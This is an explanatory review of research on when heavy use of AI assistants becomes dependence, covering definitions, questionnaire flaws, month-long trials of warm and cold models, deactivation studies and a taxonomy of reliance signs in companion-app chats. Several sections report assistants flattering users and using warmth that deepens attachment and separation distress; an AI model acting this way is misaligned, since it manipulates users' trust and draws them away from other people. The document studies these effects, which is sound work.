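# How an AI assistant should notice and respond to a user's growing dependence across sessions

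## What counts as dependence on an assistant, and what is only heavy use?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write, program, study, plan and talk through their troubles, and many come back every day. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have begun to ask when that habit turns into dependence, but they do not yet agree on what dependence means.

Reliance is a neutral term for turning to the assistant for help or comfort. Someone who runs every contract past an assistant before signing relies on it heavily and may be better off for it. Reliance becomes dependence when it turns compulsive, when it crowds out other sources of help, or when it leaves the person unable to cope or decide without the assistant. This change usually takes many sessions, which are continuous conversations separated by breaks. Some assistants have memory, which is information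 about the user that the system keeps from earlier sessions and gives to the model in later ones. The provider is the company that runs the assistant.

Emotional dependence on an assistant is dependence for comfort, reassurance or company, and task dependence is dependence for thinking, deciding or skilled work. Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) make much the same distinction in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* They use "cognitive dependence" for people handing their thinking and reasoning to the AI, and "emotional dependence" for people relying on it to relieve stress and bad feelings.

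A person can rely on an assistant for both tasks and emotional relief. A student who hands over an essay the night before a deadline gets the essay and some relief from dread. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and noticed that research on task reliance repeatedly finds emotional correlates such as academic stress. They hypothesize that constant availability and freedom from judgement encourage both kinds of reliance.

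### Why time spent is a poor measure

For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Those 74 typically used a chatbot several times a day, and their use had typically "increased a lot" over time. The others typically used one several times a week, and their use had increased only a little. The length of a typical session did not distinguish the two groups. This gives little support to the rule, which the paper notes some US states already have, that companion chatbots must show a warning after three hours of use.

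Frequency and trend of use therefore seem to provide some information about dependence that session length does not. It is hard to tell how much, because people who open a chatbot ten times a day may call themselves dependent simply because they open it that often. The correlation between frequency and self-reported dependence would then partly reflect how people define the word.

A survey of older people shows more clearly that a usage count can miss differences in dependence that are linked to loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports on 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. At an average level of human contact, those users scored about 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than people who did not use AI this way. Among the 168, however, more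 dependent users were lonelier, by about 0.75 points for each additional point on the study's dependence measure, even after adjustment for frequency of use. The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether dependence deepens loneliness or lonely people become dependent.

### Losing control and losing access

A better criterion is how a person uses the assistant. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team under Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. By Dolan's account, relying on a chatbot for reassurance or to manage a mood is not automatically a disorder. Use becomes problematic when people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other priorities, or continue despite conflict and real harm. Dagnino and colleagues use nearly the same criteria. They look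 for impaired functioning, loss of control or distress, and explicitly do not count habit, or even attachment, as a problem in itself.

In decision-making, the sign of dependence is lost autonomy. Someone who asks for advice and then makes up her own mind keeps her autonomy. One respondent in the study by Milton and colleagues had come to feel a need to consult a chatbot before deciding at all, which is a different condition even if both people type the same question.

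Compulsion and crowding out happen in a person's life, and often only that person can report them. So researchers also look at what happens when the assistant is unavailable. Chen and colleagues define emotional dependence as reliance that comes with emotional disruption or reduced control, and they count distress during an outage as one sign of it. For dependence on task help, an experiment can test this directly. Dagnino and colleagues cite one in which students who had been working with AI help did notably worse at problem-solving and coding once they no longer had it.

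Heavy use is more likely to be dependence if the person will at some point have to do the task unaided, as a student will in an exam, and if she cannot start it without help, rather than just being slower. Doing worse without the assistant is not enough, because by that standard everyone who owns a calculator would be dependent on it.

Distress at losing an assistant is just as ambiguous. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) likens those reactions to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) offers a milder reading: distress may be an expected response when a support service suddenly disappears, and may also be a matter for consumer protection. The milder reading is the fairer default, since a patient whose therapist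 left town without notice would also be upset, and we wouldn't call that addiction. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues quote a user who said, after GPT-5 replaced the older model GPT-4o, "I lost my only friend overnight." The word "only" is worrying because it points to a crowding out of other relationships that had happened well before the model went away.

Used together, the two criteria make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Loss of access reveals what a user has not noticed or would not admit, but it happens rarely, and a bad reaction to it has several possible explanations. Loss of control is closer to what clinicians mean by harm, but someone has to ask about it.

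### Addiction, attachment or ordinary delegation

Researchers who describe dependence on chatbots as addiction can cite some cases. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries and found three patterns: escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Because the people who posted were self-selected, the entries show that some users feel addicted, but not how many. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) goes further and proposes a behavioural addiction framework, the kind psychiatrists use for addiction to an activity, such as gambling, rather than a substance. It is a viewpoint article that relies on early clinical observations.

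Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object that treating heavy chatbot use as addiction repeats earlier moral panics about new technologies and earlier research that treated everyday behaviour as a disorder. They counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Their own standard requires convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, so intensive or habitual use alone does not qualify. No official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists.

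Much of this disagreement comes from poor questionnaires. Dagnino and colleagues reviewed the items in each study and found that researchers had adapted scales designed for smartphones, computers and social media, and in one case had borrowed seven items from a scale for fast food addiction. One study's score combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first is a symptom, but anyone who finds the product useful could agree with the second. Elsewhere, a factor labelled "functional dependence" mostly measured trust in the output. Five of the eight studies that examined emotional dependence measured it with an addiction framework.

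They think the deeper problem is that a scale built on addiction criteria assumes what it should test. Such a scale may also miss what is distinctive about assistants, which, unlike gambling machines, adapt to the user's mood and simulate understanding. Questions about tolerance and withdrawal are a poor way to find out whether someone has come to prefer the assistant to other people.

Instruments like these can produce almost any estimate of how common dependence is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a questionnaire that classified 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. Yet the 74 young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent mostly disagreed with the items on the existing scales. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest option.

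Attachment is a separate claim, and its meaning is stricter than in everyday use. In classic attachment theory, as Dolan sets it out, a bond has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it for comfort in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot or talking to it daily is none of these. Impram and Szabo's team compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with such definitions and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. The original search logs did not survive, so the team had to reconstruct the set of studies and does not present it as exhaustive. The result is best read as meaning that attachment and addiction have not yet been shown.

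One view is that much of what people call AI dependence is sensible delegation. Dagnino and colleagues compare it to using calculators, search engines and written reminders: people hand over routine mental work and often perform better as a result. They want future definitions to place problematic use on a continuum that includes a category for beneficial reliance. Their evidence calls for some caution on all sides, because 20 of the 37 studies used university students, 17 came from China, and nearly all relied on surveys.

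These positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they often describe different people. A man who cannot stop a role-play at four in the morning, a widow who talks to an assistant at supper and an analyst who no longer writes her own formulas do not have the same condition. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, similarly concludes from 51 papers that reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence are different processes. Yan also rated 16 of the 22 empirical records as weaker evidence and none as better than moderate. Until better studies are available, the impairment test is the safest shared standard, since writers on every side accept that lost control and real harm matter.

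### How young adults describe it

Milton and colleagues also asked their 290 respondents to define dependence in their own words. The replies were short and written, and some described a friend or relative instead of the respondent. Three elements recurred. The first was chronic use, meaning that people used the assistant often and for everything, whether or not it suited the occasion. The second was efficiency, the wish to save time and effort. The third was delegation, in which people handed over the thinking itself when learning for a class, choosing a restaurant, making a health decision or calming down after a bad day.

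They worried about the effect on their own abilities. A programmer who had moved from writing code to reviewing it felt their coding skills begin to atrophy, and also felt a pressure to work faster that made working without AI seem not worth the time. A student relied entirely on AI to pass a math class. Another respondent wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", despite knowing that it was possible to learn without one. Several doubted whether they had ever had the skills their work seemed to show.

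Almost all of the dependence described here is task dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, perhaps partly because the researchers recruited through a newsletter for interns as well as the survey platform Prolific. Still, the dependent group more often reported using a chatbot more because it validated their thoughts and feelings.

Users' own descriptions are a limited test of dependence, because wanting to save time isn't an impairment and feeling that a skill has declined doesn't show that it has. But the loss of confidence these respondents report is itself a harm, and a scale borrowed from gambling or gaming research is unlikely to detect it.

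### Who can observe what

Suppose a woman asks an assistant most nights whether she was in the right in an argument with her husband. A model without memory has access only to tonight's session, so unless she mentions the other nights, nothing in the text distinguishes her from someone asking for the first time.

A model with memory can notice dependence more easily than one without, but how much it can notice depends on what the memory contains. If the system has stored only that a user is "having difficulties in her marriage", with no dates, the model can't tell whether she is bringing it up more often. With a summary of each session, it can see how often she returns to the subject and whether she has gone from asking for a second opinion to asking what to do. Either record is incomplete, because the system stores only part of what she chose to type.

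The provider holds the usage logs, so its systems can count and date a user's sessions and compare this month with the last without her mentioning any of it. They can also scan conversations across many users, and researchers can combine such records with what people report about themselves. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a project that surveyed roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users and also analysed their conversations. After an outage, the logs would show how quickly she came back, but not whether she spent the evening in distress or rang her sister. If her use fell, the logs would not show whether she had recovered or switched to a rival product.

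Most of the facts that distinguish dependence from reliance are missing from these records, but the woman and the people around her know them. In the study by Milton and colleagues, one bystander described someone who had to pause in every conversation to look up answers with AI. A provider's logs would show that habit as scattered, very short sessions.

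## Does repeated use make people more dependent?

To find out whether repeated use causes dependence, researchers have to randomly assign people to different kinds of assistant, or to none, and follow them for weeks. Otherwise, a link between use and dependence might only mean that lonely or troubled people turn to assistants more. Several teams have now run such trials. Together, their results indicate that a warm, personal manner makes people more attached to an assistant within a month, and that flattery makes them more willing to ask it for advice. Ordinary use also seems to slightly reduce people's contact with others, but no trial has yet shown that it causes the compulsion or helplessness of full dependence.

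### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial. The researchers paid 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, whether the conversations were about emotional and personal matters or about UK policy, and whether the model had memory of earlier sessions.

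Relationship-seeking is behaviour that invites a personal bond. In this trial it meant humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, growing self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. The researchers controlled it with a steering vector. While a language model generates a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained another list, v, that shifts activations towards relationship-seeking, and added λv to each activation h at one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The multiplier λ was −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0 and was warmest at +1.

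Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. The team simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore mostly got the version they were randomly assigned.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

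Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes without enjoying them anymore. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the AI had been. They measured wanting by asking once a week how strongly participants agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call "separation distress". Each scale ran from 0 to 100.

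In the first session, people found the warm versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people found the warm versions a little less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. The appeal of warmth was therefore less lasting than first impressions suggested. This matters for training because developers usually collect preferences from single conversations.

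Separation distress, by contrast, rose in every group by about 1.9 points a week, even as people felt less and less understood by the AI. Distress was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose slightly faster where the model was warmer. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so part of it may be sadness at an ending. The gap between warm and cold versions is stronger evidence that warmth itself increases distress, because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

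Of the five levels of warmth in the trial, the moderate one (λ = +0.5) produced the most engagement, attachment and desire for future AI companionship. Scores were lower at +1, perhaps because heavy displays of emotion from a machine make people uneasy. The team also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model had a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary commercial models were already close to the level with the strongest effects. Models released since then may score higher or lower.

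The researchers then fitted separate trend lines to each person's liking and wanting. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more while wanting it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming.

The researchers compared the groups using the number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must receive the riskier treatment for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups. The number was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, and also for emotional conversations compared with political ones, which means about four extra cases per hundred people in each comparison. It was 11 for people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations compared with people who had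 neither, or about nine extra cases per hundred.

The 23.0% counts everyone whose enjoyment fell while their sadness rose, whether the changes were slight or a sign of real trouble, so it is not the share of users whom AI makes dependent. Everyone in the trial also used AI, so we can't tell how many people would show a similar pattern with a daily quiz or a pen pal. The numbers needed to harm are better evidence because they rest on random assignment, although the two results of 23 are statistically fairly weak (one-sided p-values of 0.025 and 0.015). They still measure only an early warning pattern, and the schedule fixed how often people talked to the AI, which left them little chance to lose control of their use.

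### Repetition, memory and saying goodbye

Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Among them, a warm model did not reliably change how much they expected to seek AI companionship. Among people who had sessions over four weeks, a warm model raised that expectation by about 5.8 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 7.5. This difference suggests that repetition matters, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or many.

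The effect of emotional conversations on reliance also grew during the month. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could bring problems to the AI between sessions and whether they had acted on its advice. People who discussed emotional topics scored 7.2 points higher than those who discussed political ones in the first week, and 10.1 points higher by the fourth. This is some of the best evidence that reliance can build up with use. Part of the gap is unsurprising, however, because advice about sleep or a quarrel is easier to act on than a debate about policy.

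Memory mostly made no measurable difference to liking, attachment or wellbeing. In the groups with memory, the system gave the model summaries of a participant's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, scoring the AI's apparent memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 without it. But memory moved people only about 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend, while a warm manner moved them more than 14. One possible reason is that warmth created an illusion of memory. Even without memory, the warm versions seemed more personalised than the cold ones.

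At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% still chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The question was about their feelings towards the AI, so some may have been annoyed by a curt reply rather than grieving. The result still gives reason to doubt that making an assistant as cold as possible is a harmless way to prevent attachment.

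Four weeks of talking to a warm model brought no lasting benefit. People felt slightly better immediately after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. The warm and cold groups finished with similar scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, however. Relative to people who had only one session, the policy group had improved slightly and the emotional group had stayed the same, though this comparison was not randomised.

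### Do heavy users become dependent, or do dependent people use more?

People often cite two 2025 studies from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a trial and a study of platform records, as proof that heavy use breeds dependence. The trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), required participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

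Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to use it. Someone who was becoming dependent would stay longer, and so might someone who was having a bad month for other reasons. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary by OpenAI and the MIT team, describes these links as correlations.

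Daily use was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes, barely above the required minimum. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, which would be light use for someone who works with an assistant.

The trial also could not easily have detected dependence developing from nothing. It had no group without AI, and the researchers first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, after any early change had already happened. At that point the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

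Random assignment does allow a comparison between voice and text. Fang and colleagues report that people with either voice ended up less emotionally dependent than people with text, once the analysis held time spent constant. But the assigned mode itself affected that time. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. People who chose to type for ten minutes may differ in many ways from people who found it easy to chat aloud for ten, and random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as having found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, and that reading is safer to rely on than the adjusted differences.

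For the platform study, Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Automated classifiers labelled each conversation for emotional cues, such as a request for support, and the team fitted a trend line to the daily share of each user's conversations that contained a given cue. For most users with enough days of use to analyse, the line was flat or falling, but for a small group it clearly rose.

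This counts against the idea that heavy use steadily becomes more emotional in everyone. However, people entered the study only on a day when they were among the thousand heaviest voice users, so the records could miss any growth that led up to that day. Where the cues did increase, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a divorce or a bereavement.

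### Drifting into emotional support

Many people who confide in an assistant did not plan to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support usually grows out of ordinary tasks. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry she is with a colleague, and gets a kind answer. The next time she is upset, she remembers it. The paper calls this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steer later ones. A good experience raises her expectations of the AI, and turning to friends, who may be asleep, busy or judgemental, begins to seem like more trouble.

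Their main evidence comes from a 28-day study of 981 ChatGPT users, which matches the MIT trial in design. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could choose any topic, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

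The researchers assigned the topics, so the difference between personal and impersonal conversations is good evidence that even five minutes a day of personal talk can change where people say they would turn. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the group that changed most was told to discuss personal matters. The people who could choose their own topics are a closer match, but some of them may have wanted a confidant from the start.

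A changed preference is also not the same as dependence. At typical levels of use, people in the trial who were assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to limit memory across sessions in emotional conversations, because they think such memory speeds up attachment. Kirk and colleagues' results give that proposal little support, at least over four weeks. Months of shared history might have a different effect.

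*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) is the longest follow-up so far, though a small one. It returned to a 2024 experiment in which 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, working through social and emotional scenarios, while 60 others carried on as usual. The daily users grew more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a rise in dependency. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered a new survey, and the two original groups still did not reliably differ.

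Problematic use was uncommon, with only seven people scoring above the midpoint of the scale. People who had said a year earlier that they used AI at least partly for company scored about half a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. So did people who had used it to escape stress or problems. What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Emotional use statistically accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problems, while frequency accounted for 22%.

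Those percentages probably make the explanation look stronger than it is. Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the questions overlap. The first measure covers using AI to manage feelings, and the second partly covers turning to it for relief from anxiety or helplessness, so someone who agrees with one will tend to agree with the other. The study also had no earlier measure of problematic use, so it cannot show that anybody's problems had grown.

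The study offers a small test of the idea that loneliness precedes problematic use. Loneliness in 2024 was almost uncorrelated with problematic use in 2025 (0.03), although people who were lonelier in 2025 reported more problematic use that year (0.29). If lonely people developed problematic use over time, the first correlation should have been higher. But with 114 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

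### Does flattery keep people coming back?

Assistants often agree with users too readily, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people in total, participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Willingness to use a model again is reliance, not the dependence named in the paper's title.

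Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery over a longer period in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group with no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, and none had memory.

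People normally prefer to take such questions to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering version than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. These effects are small, and the shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, so the experiment does not show it building up with each session. Users' sense that the AI understood them did keep growing, even though it began every conversation with no information about them.

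In the trial of warm and cold models, some of the attachment to the warm versions may have been a response to agreement, because those versions were probably more flattering as well. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector on a standard measure of sycophancy, scores rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. An assistant could in principle be friendly without agreeing with everything, but nobody has yet run a month-long trial of that combination. Users also might not choose such an assistant. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% picked the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

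### What happens when people do something else

Most of this evidence compares one kind of AI with another. Measuring the effect of use itself requires comparing it with time spent on something else. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes each evening for five days and to keep a journal for another five days, in random order. Scores for dependency on generative AI were nearly identical, at 2.66 out of 5 after chatting and 2.61 after journaling. Self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling.

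This is only mildly reassuring. Five days is a very short time to become dependent on anything. The researchers took no measurements beforehand, so they could not see whether dependency had risen in both weeks. About half the students chatted first, so any effect could have lasted into their week of journaling.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a somewhat longer trial that also found little sign that AI companions are especially dangerous. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

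Studies of new users may miss dependence, since it could take months or years to develop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore studied existing users. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants, some for two weeks and a comparison group for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of their recorded conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

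Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often. Some had started asking relatives or colleagues for the recipes and ideas they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT.

Lonely people may use assistants more than others do, but that cannot explain this result, because the people who stopped for two weeks were chosen at random. The most likely explanation is that everyday use was replacing some human contact and making people slightly lonelier. The result is somewhat uncertain because more people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group (26% versus 14%), but it held up in an analysis that corrected for dropout.

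Loneliness fell most among people who had held a ChatGPT account longest, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. That would fit a slow change in habits over months or years, but people chose when to open an account, and early adopters may differ in other ways.

Most participants do not seem to have found stopping especially hard. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had no detected or admitted lapse. But the study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most dependent users would probably have refused.

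## Which signs of rising reliance show up in conversations?

The trials mostly measured dependence with questionnaires, but an assistant in ordinary use has little evidence beyond what people type. Researchers have catalogued signs of reliance in real conversations on companion apps and general assistants. Software can detect many expressions of closeness, trust and need. It is worse at detecting when users have lost control of their use or when that use is crowding out other people, partly because users seldom mention these problems.

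### Fourteen behaviours on companion apps

The most detailed list is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. It covers 14 behaviours that may indicate "emotional overreliance", their term for something close to emotional dependence, and 35 kinds of harm, such as distress, lost autonomy and isolation. They kept the behaviours and harms separate so that they could check whether the two occur together.

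The chat transcripts came from adult users of Replika and Character.AI who had donated them to an earlier study. The team removed 41 that were purely role-play, because a character's declaration of love is little evidence of how the user feels. That left 114 transcripts, some covering many sessions, from 110 people. Three to five coders labelled each transcript message by message, and the team kept a label only if most of the coders agreed on it.

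At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), and at least one observable harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). The table shows how often each behaviour occurred, how well the coders agreed on it, and how well the best automatic detector found it.

Agreement is Krippendorff's α, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than guessing. The detector score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged messages that show the behaviour, and R is recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags.

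| Behaviour | Messages | Transcripts | Coder agreement (α) | Best detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Relies on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge feelings or personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
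| Takes on its mood | 32 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Is hurt by conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Feels no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

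The most common behaviours are weak signs of dependence. Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion account for 62% of all labels. The definition of trust is broad enough to include asking for personal advice. Someone who tells a chatbot that her parents have been fighting is relying on it but may not be dependent on it. The 63.2% is therefore best read as the share of transcripts with some emotional reliance. That share would probably be lower for a general assistant, since these people had chosen apps designed for companionship.

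Even where the behaviours occurred, they took up little of the conversation. The typical transcript among the 72 had four labelled messages, but five contained about 61% of all labelled messages. This repetition by a few people is more informative than the headline percentage, because one needy message after a bad day is normal.

The evidence that these behaviours come with harm is weak. The most frequent harms were negative emotions, with 37 instances, and "dependency", with 19. But dependency is nearly the same thing as the overreliance on the other list, so the two overlap partly by definition. Some of the negative emotion was simply exasperation. When one man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked his name. His anger looks more like a reaction to a bad product than a result of relying on it.

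A woman who asked a chatbot for advice about her boyfriend felt sad to be confiding in an AI, because it seemed she had no one else. She also told it that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly. This case is more worrying than an affectionate message because it combines isolation with surrendered judgement. However, Nguyen and colleagues had only 12 such transcripts and no experiment, so they can't show that the behaviours led to the harm.

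### Why two important signs went undetected

The team built the detectors with three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, and ran them on its own machines to keep the conversations private. Each model received the definition of one behaviour and a marked message, with up to five messages on either side for context, and answered yes or no. The team tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting, including majority votes among the three models. A behaviour counted as detectable if at least one combination reached an F1 of 0.70 and an average of 0.80 across the yes and no answers.

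Twelve behaviours passed. Most are things people say outright, so a few lines are enough to recognise them. For example, a detector can recognise a user's statement that nobody else understands her without information about last month. Treating the AI as a companion only just passed, probably because warmth towards a chatbot looks much like ordinary friendly language.

The scores somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. The team picked the best of the 24 combinations using the same messages it then used to report the scores. Real cases also made up a fifth of the test sets. They are much rarer in normal use, so more of the flags there would be false alarms. The detector scored 0.96 on fear of losing the companion, but those examples came from only two transcripts, so it may do worse when other people express that fear.

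Every combination missed every example of the remaining two behaviours, compulsive return and feeling no need to talk to others. These matter more than most of the twelve that passed, because they are signs that the user has lost control of their use and that the assistant is crowding out other people. A provider using these detectors would miss both signs while getting many flags for intimacy.

One reason for the failure is that there were very few examples to detect. The coders confirmed five messages in which a user felt no need for other people, and only one that showed compulsive return. We can't tell much from one missed example about how a detector would do with a hundred.

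But more examples might not be enough. Under the study's definition, compulsive return requires a person to report that they struggle to control their use and keep coming back despite trying to stop or knowing that it does harm. Someone who comes back every night without mentioning it doesn't qualify. The data also left little chance to observe a return. Among the 63 people whose histories had usable timestamps, the median history covered two sessions and 0.1 days (about two and a half hours). The detectors processed at most 11 messages at a time.

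Crowding out mostly happens outside the chat. Nguyen and colleagues think usage records over time and people's own reports would capture both behaviours better than text alone.

Users' claims that the AI is uniquely understanding can partly substitute for direct evidence that it is displacing other people in their lives, and detectors were good at finding such claims. But the claims are far from proof, because people exaggerate to someone who has just helped them, and a user who calls a chatbot irreplaceable may still spend the weekend with friends.

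### What happens when the assistant is unavailable?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a stricter approach in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that an assistant might weaken people's grasp of reality, their own values or their control over their actions. A small model set aside about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on seven scales, including "reliance and dependency".

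Its four levels depend mainly on how the person gets on without the AI:

- **None:** the assistant is one resource among many, and the person functions normally without it.
- **Mild:** the person still manages alone but is less comfortable or confident doing so. The rubric's example is a student preparing for medical board exams who has come to find studying alone strange.
- **Moderate:** the person struggles without the assistant and takes most problems to it first. In one example, a user returns three times in a day about a conflict with a boss, having tried journaling and talking to a partner.
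- **Severe:** the person can't function without it. One imagined user had to stop himself from opening the app to decide what to have for lunch.

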